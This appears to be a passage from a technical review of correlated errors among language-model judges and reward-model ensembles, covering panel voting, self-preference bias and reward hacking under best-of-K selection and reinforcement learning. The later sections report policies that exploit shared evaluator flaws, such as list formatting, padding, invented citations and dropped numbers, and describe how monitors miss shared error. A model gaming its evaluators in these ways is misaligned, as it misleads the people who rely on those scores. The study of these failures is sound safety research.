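Kohli also simulated a panel of ten people by drawing ten labels at random from each item's human annotations. The votes are independent given the item, so any correlation across items comes from the items, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of programmers. The ten simulated people still counted as only 5.8 independent voters on MNLI-m, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on αNLI.

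Putting these results back into the design-effect formula gives the correlations behind them:

| | MNLI-m | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation of simulated people | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Error correlation of the nine judges | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| n_eff of nine simulated people | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| n_eff of the nine judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

On αNLI, differences in difficulty between items would by themselves reduce nine judges to an effective number of about four, and whatever else the judges have in common reduces it to 2.5. On MNLI-m, differences between items explain much less of the reduction. Their true effect could be larger on both datasets, because the items that language models find hard may not be the ones people disagree on.

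Kohli concludes that the deficit appears specific to language-model judges. But the comparison favours people, because the answer key is their own majority vote. If most people misread an item, their mistake becomes the correct answer. The simulation also draws each label separately, so it can't reproduce any habits that real annotators share.

### What a unanimous verdict is worth

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI-m items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. With a sample of 319, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 13%. Independent judges with the same error rates would be wrong on about 0.02% of the items on which they were unanimous.

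| Split of the nine votes | Items | Majority right | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

The majority's error rate more than doubled when the vote went from 9–0 to 8–1. With more than one dissenter, the size of the majority was a poor guide to its reliability. A 7–2 verdict was no more reliable than a 6–3 one, and the majority in a 5–4 split was wrong more often than right.

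Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a unanimous verdict should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds that a label is correct by

P(all nine choose the label, if it is correct) / P(all nine choose the label, if it is wrong)

The nine judges were unanimous and right on 29% of items, and unanimous and wrong on 2.9%. If the three labels are equally common and the wrong verdicts fall evenly on the two wrong labels, the chance that all nine choose a particular wrong label is 1.45%. A unanimous verdict for a label is then 0.29/0.0145 = 20 times as likely when that label is right as when a particular other label is right. An error rate of 0.02% among unanimous verdicts would imply a factor of about 10,000.

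| Belief that the label is correct, before the verdict | After nine real judges agree | After nine independent judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 99.9% |
| 33% | 91% | 99.98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.99% |

If a reader had good reason to doubt a label, considerable doubt therefore remains after nine judges endorse it. On the same assumptions, one judge's vote multiplies the odds by 0.675/0.1625 = 4.2, and two independent judges who agree multiply them by 17. Unanimity among these nine is slightly stronger evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

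The factor of 20 is an average, and some unanimous verdicts deserve more trust than others. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items that people disagreed about most and five from the third they disagreed about least. On about half of the 51, the panel wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. A unanimous "contradiction" is therefore weaker evidence than a unanimous "entailment".

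Unanimity was more reliable in *SynthAVE*. Two annotators each rechecked 100 product labels on which all 21 judges had agreed, and neither found a mistake. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate is probably below 3%. But the individual judges were right about 88% of the time. Every rechecked verdict also matched the label that the product's generator had intended, so the evidence for each label was stronger than a panel's vote alone.

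### When a panel beats its best member

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using several small judges instead of one large one. Their panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost about an eighth to a seventh as much to run as GPT-4. The judges checked whether answers to three sets of questions contained the reference answer. The table gives their agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

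| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average panel member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but mostly because its members were better at the task. On Natural Questions, the panel's kappa was 0.136 higher than GPT-4's. The average member's kappa was 0.109 higher, and voting added the other 0.027. GPT-4's lower score was also partly due to its prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was reasoning too much about a simple comparison, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

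The panel did slightly better than its best member on two sets and slightly worse on the third. It was more clearly ahead in ranking chatbots. Its scores correlated at 0.917 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of replies, compared with 0.883 for its two best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

A panel beats its best member when voting improves on the average member by more than the best member does. On MNLI-m, the panel and the best judge in Kohli's study nearly tied. The average judge was right on 67.5% of items, voting added 4.5 points, and the best judge was 4.3 points above average. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat its best judge by more. The average judge was right on 88.0% of products, voting added 7.2 points, and the best judge was 4.1 points above average. The effective number of judges, n_eff, compares a panel with its average member, so a low n_eff is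 compatible with either a near tie or a clear win over the best judge.

#### Finding the best judge

A user needs labelled items to identify the best judge, and the best judge on one task may be mediocre on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of Kohli's nine judges on SNLI and RewardBench. On MNLI-m it was right on 68.3% of items, 3.7 points below the panel, so a user who had chosen it for its SNLI result would have done better with all nine. Using a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge, even if the panel can't match a good one.

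The highest of nine measured accuracies also tends to slightly overstate that judge's true accuracy, because the ranking depends partly on luck. With 1,000 items, the standard error of each accuracy is about one point, so luck could easily determine which judge comes first in the near-tie on MNLI-m, but it can't explain the best judge's 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

#### The answer key in SynthAVE

The panel's advantage in *SynthAVE* is less certain than it looks, because the panel helped set the answer key. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a stated property, such as "colour: silver", was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. A generator had written the description to fit one of these labels. For 89% of products, the panel's majority matched the intended label, which then became the key without human review. An expert decided the rest.

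As a result, when the panel and the generator make the same mistake, the key always scores the panel as right and any judge that spotted the mistake as wrong. An annotator who rechecked 400 of the unreviewed labels overturned 12, which implies that about 2.1% of all products have such a mistake. If the best judge was right on all of them, correcting the key would lower the panel's accuracy by 2.1 points and raise the judge's by the same amount, turning the panel's 3.1-point lead into a 1.1-point deficit. Another annotator overturned only five of the 400, which would leave the panel at least 1.3 points ahead.

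The mistakes in the key also hide joint errors, so the true correlation is probably above the measured 0.36 and the true n_eff below 2.6. The reported panel accuracy of 95.2% also calls for caution, because the beta-binomial model, with an average accuracy of 88% and a correlation of 0.36, predicts only about 93% even for a panel of unlimited size. Mistakes in the key could account for most of the difference, although wrong votes that split between two labels would also raise the panel's accuracy.

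#### Repeated votes and mixed juries

Asking one judge several times adds the least to a panel's effective size. Yang and colleagues sampled repeated verdicts on LLMBar, a collection of paired answers designed to mislead judges. The errors of repeated votes correlated at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. At these correlations, any number of votes from one model would be equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent votes for MiniMax and about 1.06 for Qwen3.

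Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model were right on 48.2% of pairs, compared with 46.3% for one vote. Independent votes would have lowered accuracy, because a single vote was wrong more often than right. Juries that mixed different models were less accurate than they would have been if their votes were independent.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer judges, from September and October 2026, on nine collections of human judgments. No typical jury was significantly more accurate than its best judge. The result was the same when they used judges that read whole rubrics at once, more reasoning, or more expensive models.

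### Judges from the same company and from different companies

Users often choose judges from different companies in the hope that their errors will differ. The measured benefit depends on what the alternative is.

| What the two judges have in common | Task | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt, sampled repeatedly | LLMBar | 0.66–0.97 |
| Same model, different prompts | Product labels | 0.53 |
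| Same company, different models | MNLI-m | 0.44 |
| Same company, different models | RewardBench | 0.54 |
| Different companies | Product labels | 0.34 |
| Different companies | MNLI-m | 0.39 |
| Different companies | RewardBench | 0.43 |

It is safest to compare correlations within a task, because harder or more uneven items raise all of them. *SynthAVE* used only one model from each company, so its figure of 0.53 for judges "within a family" compares one model with itself under different prompts, not two models from the same company. Kohli reports only two pairs of models from the same company, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. On MNLI-m, these pairs were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different companies.

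Using different models instead of rewording the prompt for one model makes a panel more independent and more accurate. By the design-effect formula, three prompts for one model in *SynthAVE* are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, and three models from different companies to about 1.8. The majority vote was right on 89.9% of products on average with the three prompts and 91.8% with the three models. Replacing one company's model with another company's helps less reliably. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). The least correlated pair, Gemini with Llama 4 Scout (0.16), did too.

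Kim and colleagues compared far more pairs of models. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, about three times the chance level. Sharing a developer raised this rate by 6.6 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points.

Some models make similar errors for no apparent reason. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. Users can't rely on company names to find such pairs, but they could find them by comparing the models' verdicts on labelled items.

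#### A different kind of model

Rao and Callison-Burch looked for greater diversity by comparing three language-model judges with two models that work differently, the classifier-like Jev and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections with graded scales. The language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and correct score. For the Decider's most confident errors, the judges repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

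Confident errors are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the language-model judges gave the same answer as Jev 19 to 34 points more often than expected on six collections and 9 points more often on the seventh. Doubtful labels explain part of this overlap. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's most confident errors, and they had disagreed with one another on 62 of them.

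Shared training may also contribute. The Decider's published training code uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples, and one of the three judges was closely related to that model. Shared instructions can't fully explain why Jev and the language-model judges gave low scores, because the Decider received the same criteria but scored below the human raters on only four of the seven collections.

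### Errors become more alike as models improve

More accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, this rate was about 13.5 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average models. That is about six times the effect of having the same developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increase was 5 points, slightly less than the effect of having the same developer.

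Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models are more similar to each other, as measured by their similarity metric, CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. The trend held on both benchmarks they examined. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions than on easy ones, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

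Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this trend. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, those questions make up at most 5% of the errors of a model marked wrong on 40% of questions, but up to 20% of the errors of a model marked wrong on 10%. Two models that both know the correct answer to such a question will always match, and both will be marked wrong. Jo, Garg and Raghavan also find that most measured correlations shrink after an adjustment for question difficulty, which is another reason not to attribute the whole trend to models becoming alike.

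Whatever the cause of this trend, improving every judge on a panel lowers the average error but may also make the judges' errors more correlated. For example, the most accurate judges from each of the seven companies in Kohli's panel had an n_eff of 1.93 as a group, slightly below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven drawn from the same nine judges.

### Judges favour models that resemble them

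Correlated errors also distort a panel's verdicts when it judges other language models. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, scoring other models against its answers instead of the answer key. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. More accurate models scored too low, because the judge marked correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Models from the judge's own company often gained the most.

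Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B to be right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, at 51% compared with 41%. Across 39 models, every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for the models' accuracy.

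A judge may favor answers from its own model family because it is biased or because those answers are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated the two using models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared replies from every pair of families, for 9,312 judgments in total. The obvious measure of bias, a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others, is also affected by answer quality. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, but Qwen's replies were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

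Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges on replies from the same model family. Yi's replies received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% on average from the other three, a preference of 7.6 points. All four families showed such a preference, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. A judge also predicted its own family's text better, assigning each word or word fragment about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%, so familiarity may cause much of it.

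These preferences make the error correlation depend on whose answers the panel is judging. Two judges from one family will tend to err in the same direction when they compare replies that include one from that family, but not when they label a product or a pair of sentences. This may be why the difference between Kohli's same-company and cross-company correlations was larger on RewardBench, which compares whole answers, than on MNLI-m (0.11 versus 0.05), although two same-company pairs are too few to confirm this.

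The order of the answers is another source of shared error in such comparisons. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose the first answer 78% of the time, and in 55% of comparisons they changed their verdict when the answers were swapped. All nine of Kohli's judges also favoured the first answer on RewardBench, despite an instruction to ignore the order. When the better answer comes second, this shared bias pushes every judge towards the same mistake. Showing each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts removes the bias, but any verdict that changes with the order becomes a tie.

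## Reward-model ensembles when answers are selected to score well

The panels in the previous section judged existing answers. Developers also use evaluators to choose which answers a system gives, and the system then tends to produce answers that the evaluators overrate. An ensemble's effective number can therefore depend on how extensively the system searches for high scores, as well as on the ensemble's members.

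### How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person preferred. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that

P(a person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A one-point lead then means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

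Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so two equally good reward models can differ by a constant on any prompt. If one member of an ensemble scores every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others, the minimum score will nearly always be that member's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this problem by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

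The finished reward model has two common uses. Best-of-K sampling draws K answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. It usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's answers drift from those of the original model. A larger K or a weaker penalty selects more strongly for high-scoring answers.

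*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation towards answers with a high predicted reward but no correspondingly high value to people. Such answers are often repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style. In the worst case, called overoptimisation, further optimisation raises the score while true quality falls.

### A rare flaw that selection makes common

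Suppose five reward models make independent errors with a variance of 1, but one answer in 500 contains a flaw, such as a convincing invented citation, that makes all five score it 5 points too high. In a random sample of answers, the flaw has little effect. It adds a shared error with a variance of only 0.05, so ρ is about 0.05 and the five models have an n_eff of 4.2.

Suppose a system draws several answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. With 4 candidates, at least one answer is flawed on 0.8% of prompts. With 1,000 candidates, this rises to 86%, and a flawed answer usually gets the highest score. If the answers' true quality also has a variance of 1, the best-scoring sound answer out of 1,000 scores about 3.5 points above average, while a typical flawed answer scores 5 points above. The chosen flawed answer is usually not much better in true quality than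 a random answer, so drawing more candidates has made the system's output worse.

An n_eff of 4.2 was correct for ordinary answers, but it is a poor guide to the selected ones, because most of them contain an error that all five members share.

### Coste and colleagues: five members and a synthetic standard

Leo Gao and colleagues studied overoptimization without paying for human ratings by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the pairs that train the smaller reward models and measures the true quality of the answers those models select. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this method for the first systematic study of ensembles, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

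Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, and their largest ensemble members had 1.3 billion. Each ensemble normally had five members, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with the same settings. The members differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

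They compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

- the mean
- the minimum, so that a single low score is enough to hold an answer back
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the members' scores

In best-of-K sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single reward model, with a final gold score about 30% higher when labels were correct and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Among these rules, quality declined only under the mean with noisy labels, because one member that badly overrates an answer can raise the mean enough for that answer to win.

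Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which barely lowered quality. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which did lower quality. An ensemble of four clearly did better than an ensemble of three, but a fifth member added little.

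### Eisenstein and colleagues: where the members' differences come from

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether it matters when in training the ensemble members begin to differ. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, from which they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a pretrain ensemble had different pretraining seeds, while those of a finetune ensemble shared one pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

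The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news stories accurately. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences.

On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But they often disagreed about which answer was best. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not.

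The reward model that made the selection also overstated the improvement. The average score it gave rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the best of 64. The gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by those with different pretraining. A reward model that shares the selecting model's pretraining is therefore a poor check on it.

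A larger reward model, T5-XXL, provided the main measure of quality. The table shows how often T5-XXL scored the selected answer higher than one the language model produced without selection. The results are for the largest reward models used to select answers.

| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
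| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The plain mean did best here, although the more cautious rules came out slightly ahead on Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models.

Reinforcement learning again put more optimization pressure on the reward models. The next table gives the T5-XXL score of assistant replies after training against the smallest reward models, with ensemble scores averaged.

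| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At the strongest penalty, the three rewards look equally good. As the pressure to score well increased, quality fell later with pretrain ensembles than with the others, but it still fell.

#### Faults that every member shared

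Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific ways in which the trained language models had changed. They found five that ensembles did not prevent:

- About half of the assistant's replies became lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. People had not favoured lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected replies.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
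- The longest stretch of text that they had in common with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, since a summary that says little contains little that can be wrong.

These changes appeared whether the language model trained against individual members or the whole pretrain ensemble. The preference data slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and optimisation greatly exaggerated both. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but not for answers far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

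#### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-K sampling, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Eisenstein's group attributes the difference to using human preferences instead of synthetic labels, comparing two kinds of ensemble, and searching for specific faults.

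The synthetic standard probably matters most. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, an answer is good by definition if the gold model scores it highly. If the gold model overrates long answers, an ensemble that learns to do the same has made no error. The 25% of labels they flipped were also random, so the flips introduced no consistent error for the members to learn. Human preferences can contain consistent errors, and every member trained on them can learn the same one.

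The choice of evaluator mattered in Eisenstein's study too. A prompted PaLM 2 model with no training on the preference data detected more reward hacking than T5-XXL, which was trained on that data.

Still, the results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimization in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, even with their most cautious rules.

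### How overstatement grows with search

Afrin and Shihab calculated how much an ensemble can overstate the quality of the answer it selects. Each extra candidate brings another draw of the ensemble's average error, and selection favours large positive draws. Let v be the variance of the average error across candidates for one prompt. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance, then

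expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. Any constant by which the ensemble overrates all answers to the prompt comes on top, but it cannot change which answer wins. The selected answer's expected loss of quality, compared with the best candidate, is at most twice this bound.

Since v = σ²/n_eff, the bound equals σ√(2 log K / n_eff). Squaring the number of candidates, K, doubles log K, so n_eff must double to keep the bound the same. With an error correlation of 0.5, n_eff cannot exceed 2, however many members the ensemble has. Selecting from 100 candidates with an ensemble of unlimited size therefore gives the same bound as selecting from 10 with a single member.

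#### A best-of-32 example

Suppose the candidates' true quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and each member's error also has variance 1. Half of the error variance is shared and half is individual, so ρ = 0.5. All the quantities are normally distributed, as in the simulations Afrin and Shihab used to test their bound.

An ensemble's score then has a variance of 1 + v, and the highest of 32 scores is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. Of that highest score, a share 1/(1 + v) is true quality and a share v/(1 + v) is error. So

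quality of the selected answer = 2.07/√(1 + v)

overstatement = 2.07v/√(1 + v)

For four members, v is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625.

| Ensemble | n_eff | Quality of the selected answer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Four members, ρ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Four independent members | 4 | 1.85 | 0.46 |
| Perfect evaluator | – | 2.07 | 0 |

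Four correlated members overstate the winner's score by 1.01 points, of which 0.81 comes from shared error and 0.20 from individual error. The bound for these four is 2.08 points, about twice the actual overstatement.

In this example, more candidates always raise the true quality, because the extremes of normally distributed errors grow slowly. With the rare flaw, however, the average error of the five members has a variance of 0.25 on ordinary answers, so the formula gives at most 1.9 points of overstatement for 1,000 candidates, but the flawed winners score about 5 points too high. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition on large errors fails here, but an ordinary sample can easily miss that failure.

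### Disagreement as a warning signal

If the members disagree about an answer, at least some of them must be wrong. That makes disagreement an attractive warning signal, since measuring it requires no answer key. Afrin and Shihab show that it responds only to individual error. The shared error c raises every score by the same amount, so it drops out when one subtracts the members' mean from each score. With k members, the expected variance among their scores is

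expected disagreement = (k − 1)/k × Var(u)

where u is the individual error. They also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal the shared error.

The four members in the best-of-32 example show how misleading this can be.

| | Random answers | Selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among members | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Mean error of each member | 0 | 1.01 |
| Error correlation | 0.50 | 0.39 |
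| n_eff, from variances | 1.6 | 1.85 |
| Members' mean squared error ÷ squared error of their average | 1.6 | 1.25 |

Selection raises every member's mean error by one point without changing how much the members disagree. The usual n_eff rises when it should fall. Most selected answers have a large positive shared error, so the shared error varies less among them and the correlation between members falls. Correlation and variance don't include the mean error, which selection has increased. When the mean error is included, as in the last row, averaging helps less than it did on random answers.

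Disagreement among reward models does help detect errors that only some of them make. When Coste and colleagues trained a language model against the mean score of five reward models with correct labels, the variance among the five scores nearly tripled, because the language model had learned to produce answers that only some of the reward models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5-fold when training used the mean, but only about 20% when training penalized variance.

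*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement between judges to filter rewards. The study trained a small language model on medical questions, with scores from two language-model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, as the reward. Averaging the two judges' scores gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, compared with 0.296 for training with Gemini alone and 0.338 with DeepSeek alone. Excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. The gain over DeepSeek alone is small, but it came from removing doubtful rewards, since averaging without exclusions scored lower than DeepSeek alone.

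In the same experiments, training with any one of the judges made answers longer, and disagreement between judges would be unlikely to catch a fault they all share. Before training, about 4% of the model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training with a single judge, the share was 16% with Gemini, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with gpt-oss-120b.

Other combination rules don't solve this problem. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of one formula:

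combined reward = −t × log(average of e^(−r/t) over the members)

A very large t gives the mean of the members' scores, and a t near zero gives the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2t. Adding the same error c to every member's score adds exactly c to the combined reward for any t, so lowering t to penalize disagreement more does not reduce the error that all members share.

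Choosing training examples by disagreement has not clearly helped either. Afrin and Shihab trained one set of models on prompts where the judges disagreed most and another on random prompts. Over three training runs, the first set scored 0.023 higher on average, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three runs are too few to show a benefit or rule one out.

### What audits of real reward models found

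Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models on answers generated by two small language models. Four judges (two DeBERTa models, a Gemma model and a Mistral model) were worth 1.56 independent judges on one generator's answers and 1.49 on the other's. In best-of-32 selection, replacing a single DeBERTa judge with all four reduced overstatement by 33% and 46%, but reduced the loss of quality compared with the best candidate by only 10% and 16%. Afrin and Shihab measured quality with another reward model, whose errors look like errors that the four judges share, so the true effective numbers may be somewhat higher.

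Another audit used arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection, which have exact answers. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and five judges scored them. Only 3% of the solutions were correct, but 44 of the problems had at least one correct solution.

| Selection rule | Problems with a correct solution selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other problems | 9 |
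| CARE, which models influences that the judges share | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the judges' error covariances | 13 |

No rule was clearly better than the plain mean. Three rules each got one more problem right than the mean, a gain far smaller than the uncertainty in a test of this size. With so few correct solutions to find, though, the test could have missed a moderate difference between rules. Using all five judges beat using the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced overstatement.

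Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the overstatement for a real task. The certificate drops the assumption of roughly normal errors and uses only the known range of the scores and a measured variance. It was valid in all 855 combinations of judges, rules and search sizes that they tried, but it was never useful because every limit was as large as the scoring scale permitted. The limits were this large because the allowance for having only 80 pairs of solutions was 0.61, while the typical measured variance was 0.017. A useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

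### When more members help

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* mainly concerns selection from a fixed set of candidates. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analysed reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, assuming that training finds the best possible solution. Relative to an answer with a correct score, an answer that the reward model overrates becomes more probable by a factor of

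e^(overrating / weight of the KL penalty)

This exponential makes a weak penalty risky. If flawed answers are otherwise like the rest, the flaw that occurs in one answer in 500 and earns 5 undeserved points would appear in 23% of the trained model's answers with a penalty weight of 1, and in 98% with a weight of 0.5. The number of ensemble members doesn't affect these percentages, because all members overrate the flaw equally.

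Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider averaging n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As n grows, the true quality of the resulting language model approaches the quality it would have if trained against the average of all the reward models this process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that overall average is correct, a large enough ensemble removes the harm from reward hacking. But if the process is biased, perhaps because every member starts from the same pretrained model, the ensemble converges on the biased reward.

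The draws are independent, but the errors can still be correlated across answers, as with Eckhardt and Lee's programmers. In practice, 1/√n may also be optimistic, because its constant factor can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test the result on ensembles. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), on combining models when generating answers, derives the same 1/ρ ceiling as the design-effect formula.

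Combining different model families doesn't guarantee a correct average. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four evaluators as the reward. The evaluators were the model itself, a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral model. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

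### Measuring errors again under selection

An independent check can detect such a decline. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge decided which criteria on a written list each answer met. Three stronger judges from different model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers but took no part in the training.

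On medical answers from the untrained model, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three outside judges on 83% of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, of the criteria GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met during training, all three outside judges rejected 39% early on and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising throughout. With a stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

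Even this check missed some errors, which can happen when a check uses the same instructions as the ensemble. Strong judges preferred the answers of a model trained with the stronger judge when they used the list of criteria, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged without it. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but had become less accurate and less concise.

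The fact that two models come from different companies is also weak evidence that they are independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when simple classifiers read the models' internal activations, but did not shrink the models' blind spot. Exact answers, software tests or careful human ratings are better checks where available.

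With a suitable check, the measurement itself is simple:

1. Fix the generator, the combination rule and the intended number of candidates. Draw the candidates for several hundred prompts.
2. For each prompt, keep the answer that the ensemble selects and one random answer from the same candidates. The check then has to score only two answers per prompt, even if K is 1,000.
3. Put the members' scores and the check's scores on a common scale, using separate prompts, and calculate every member's error on both sets of answers.
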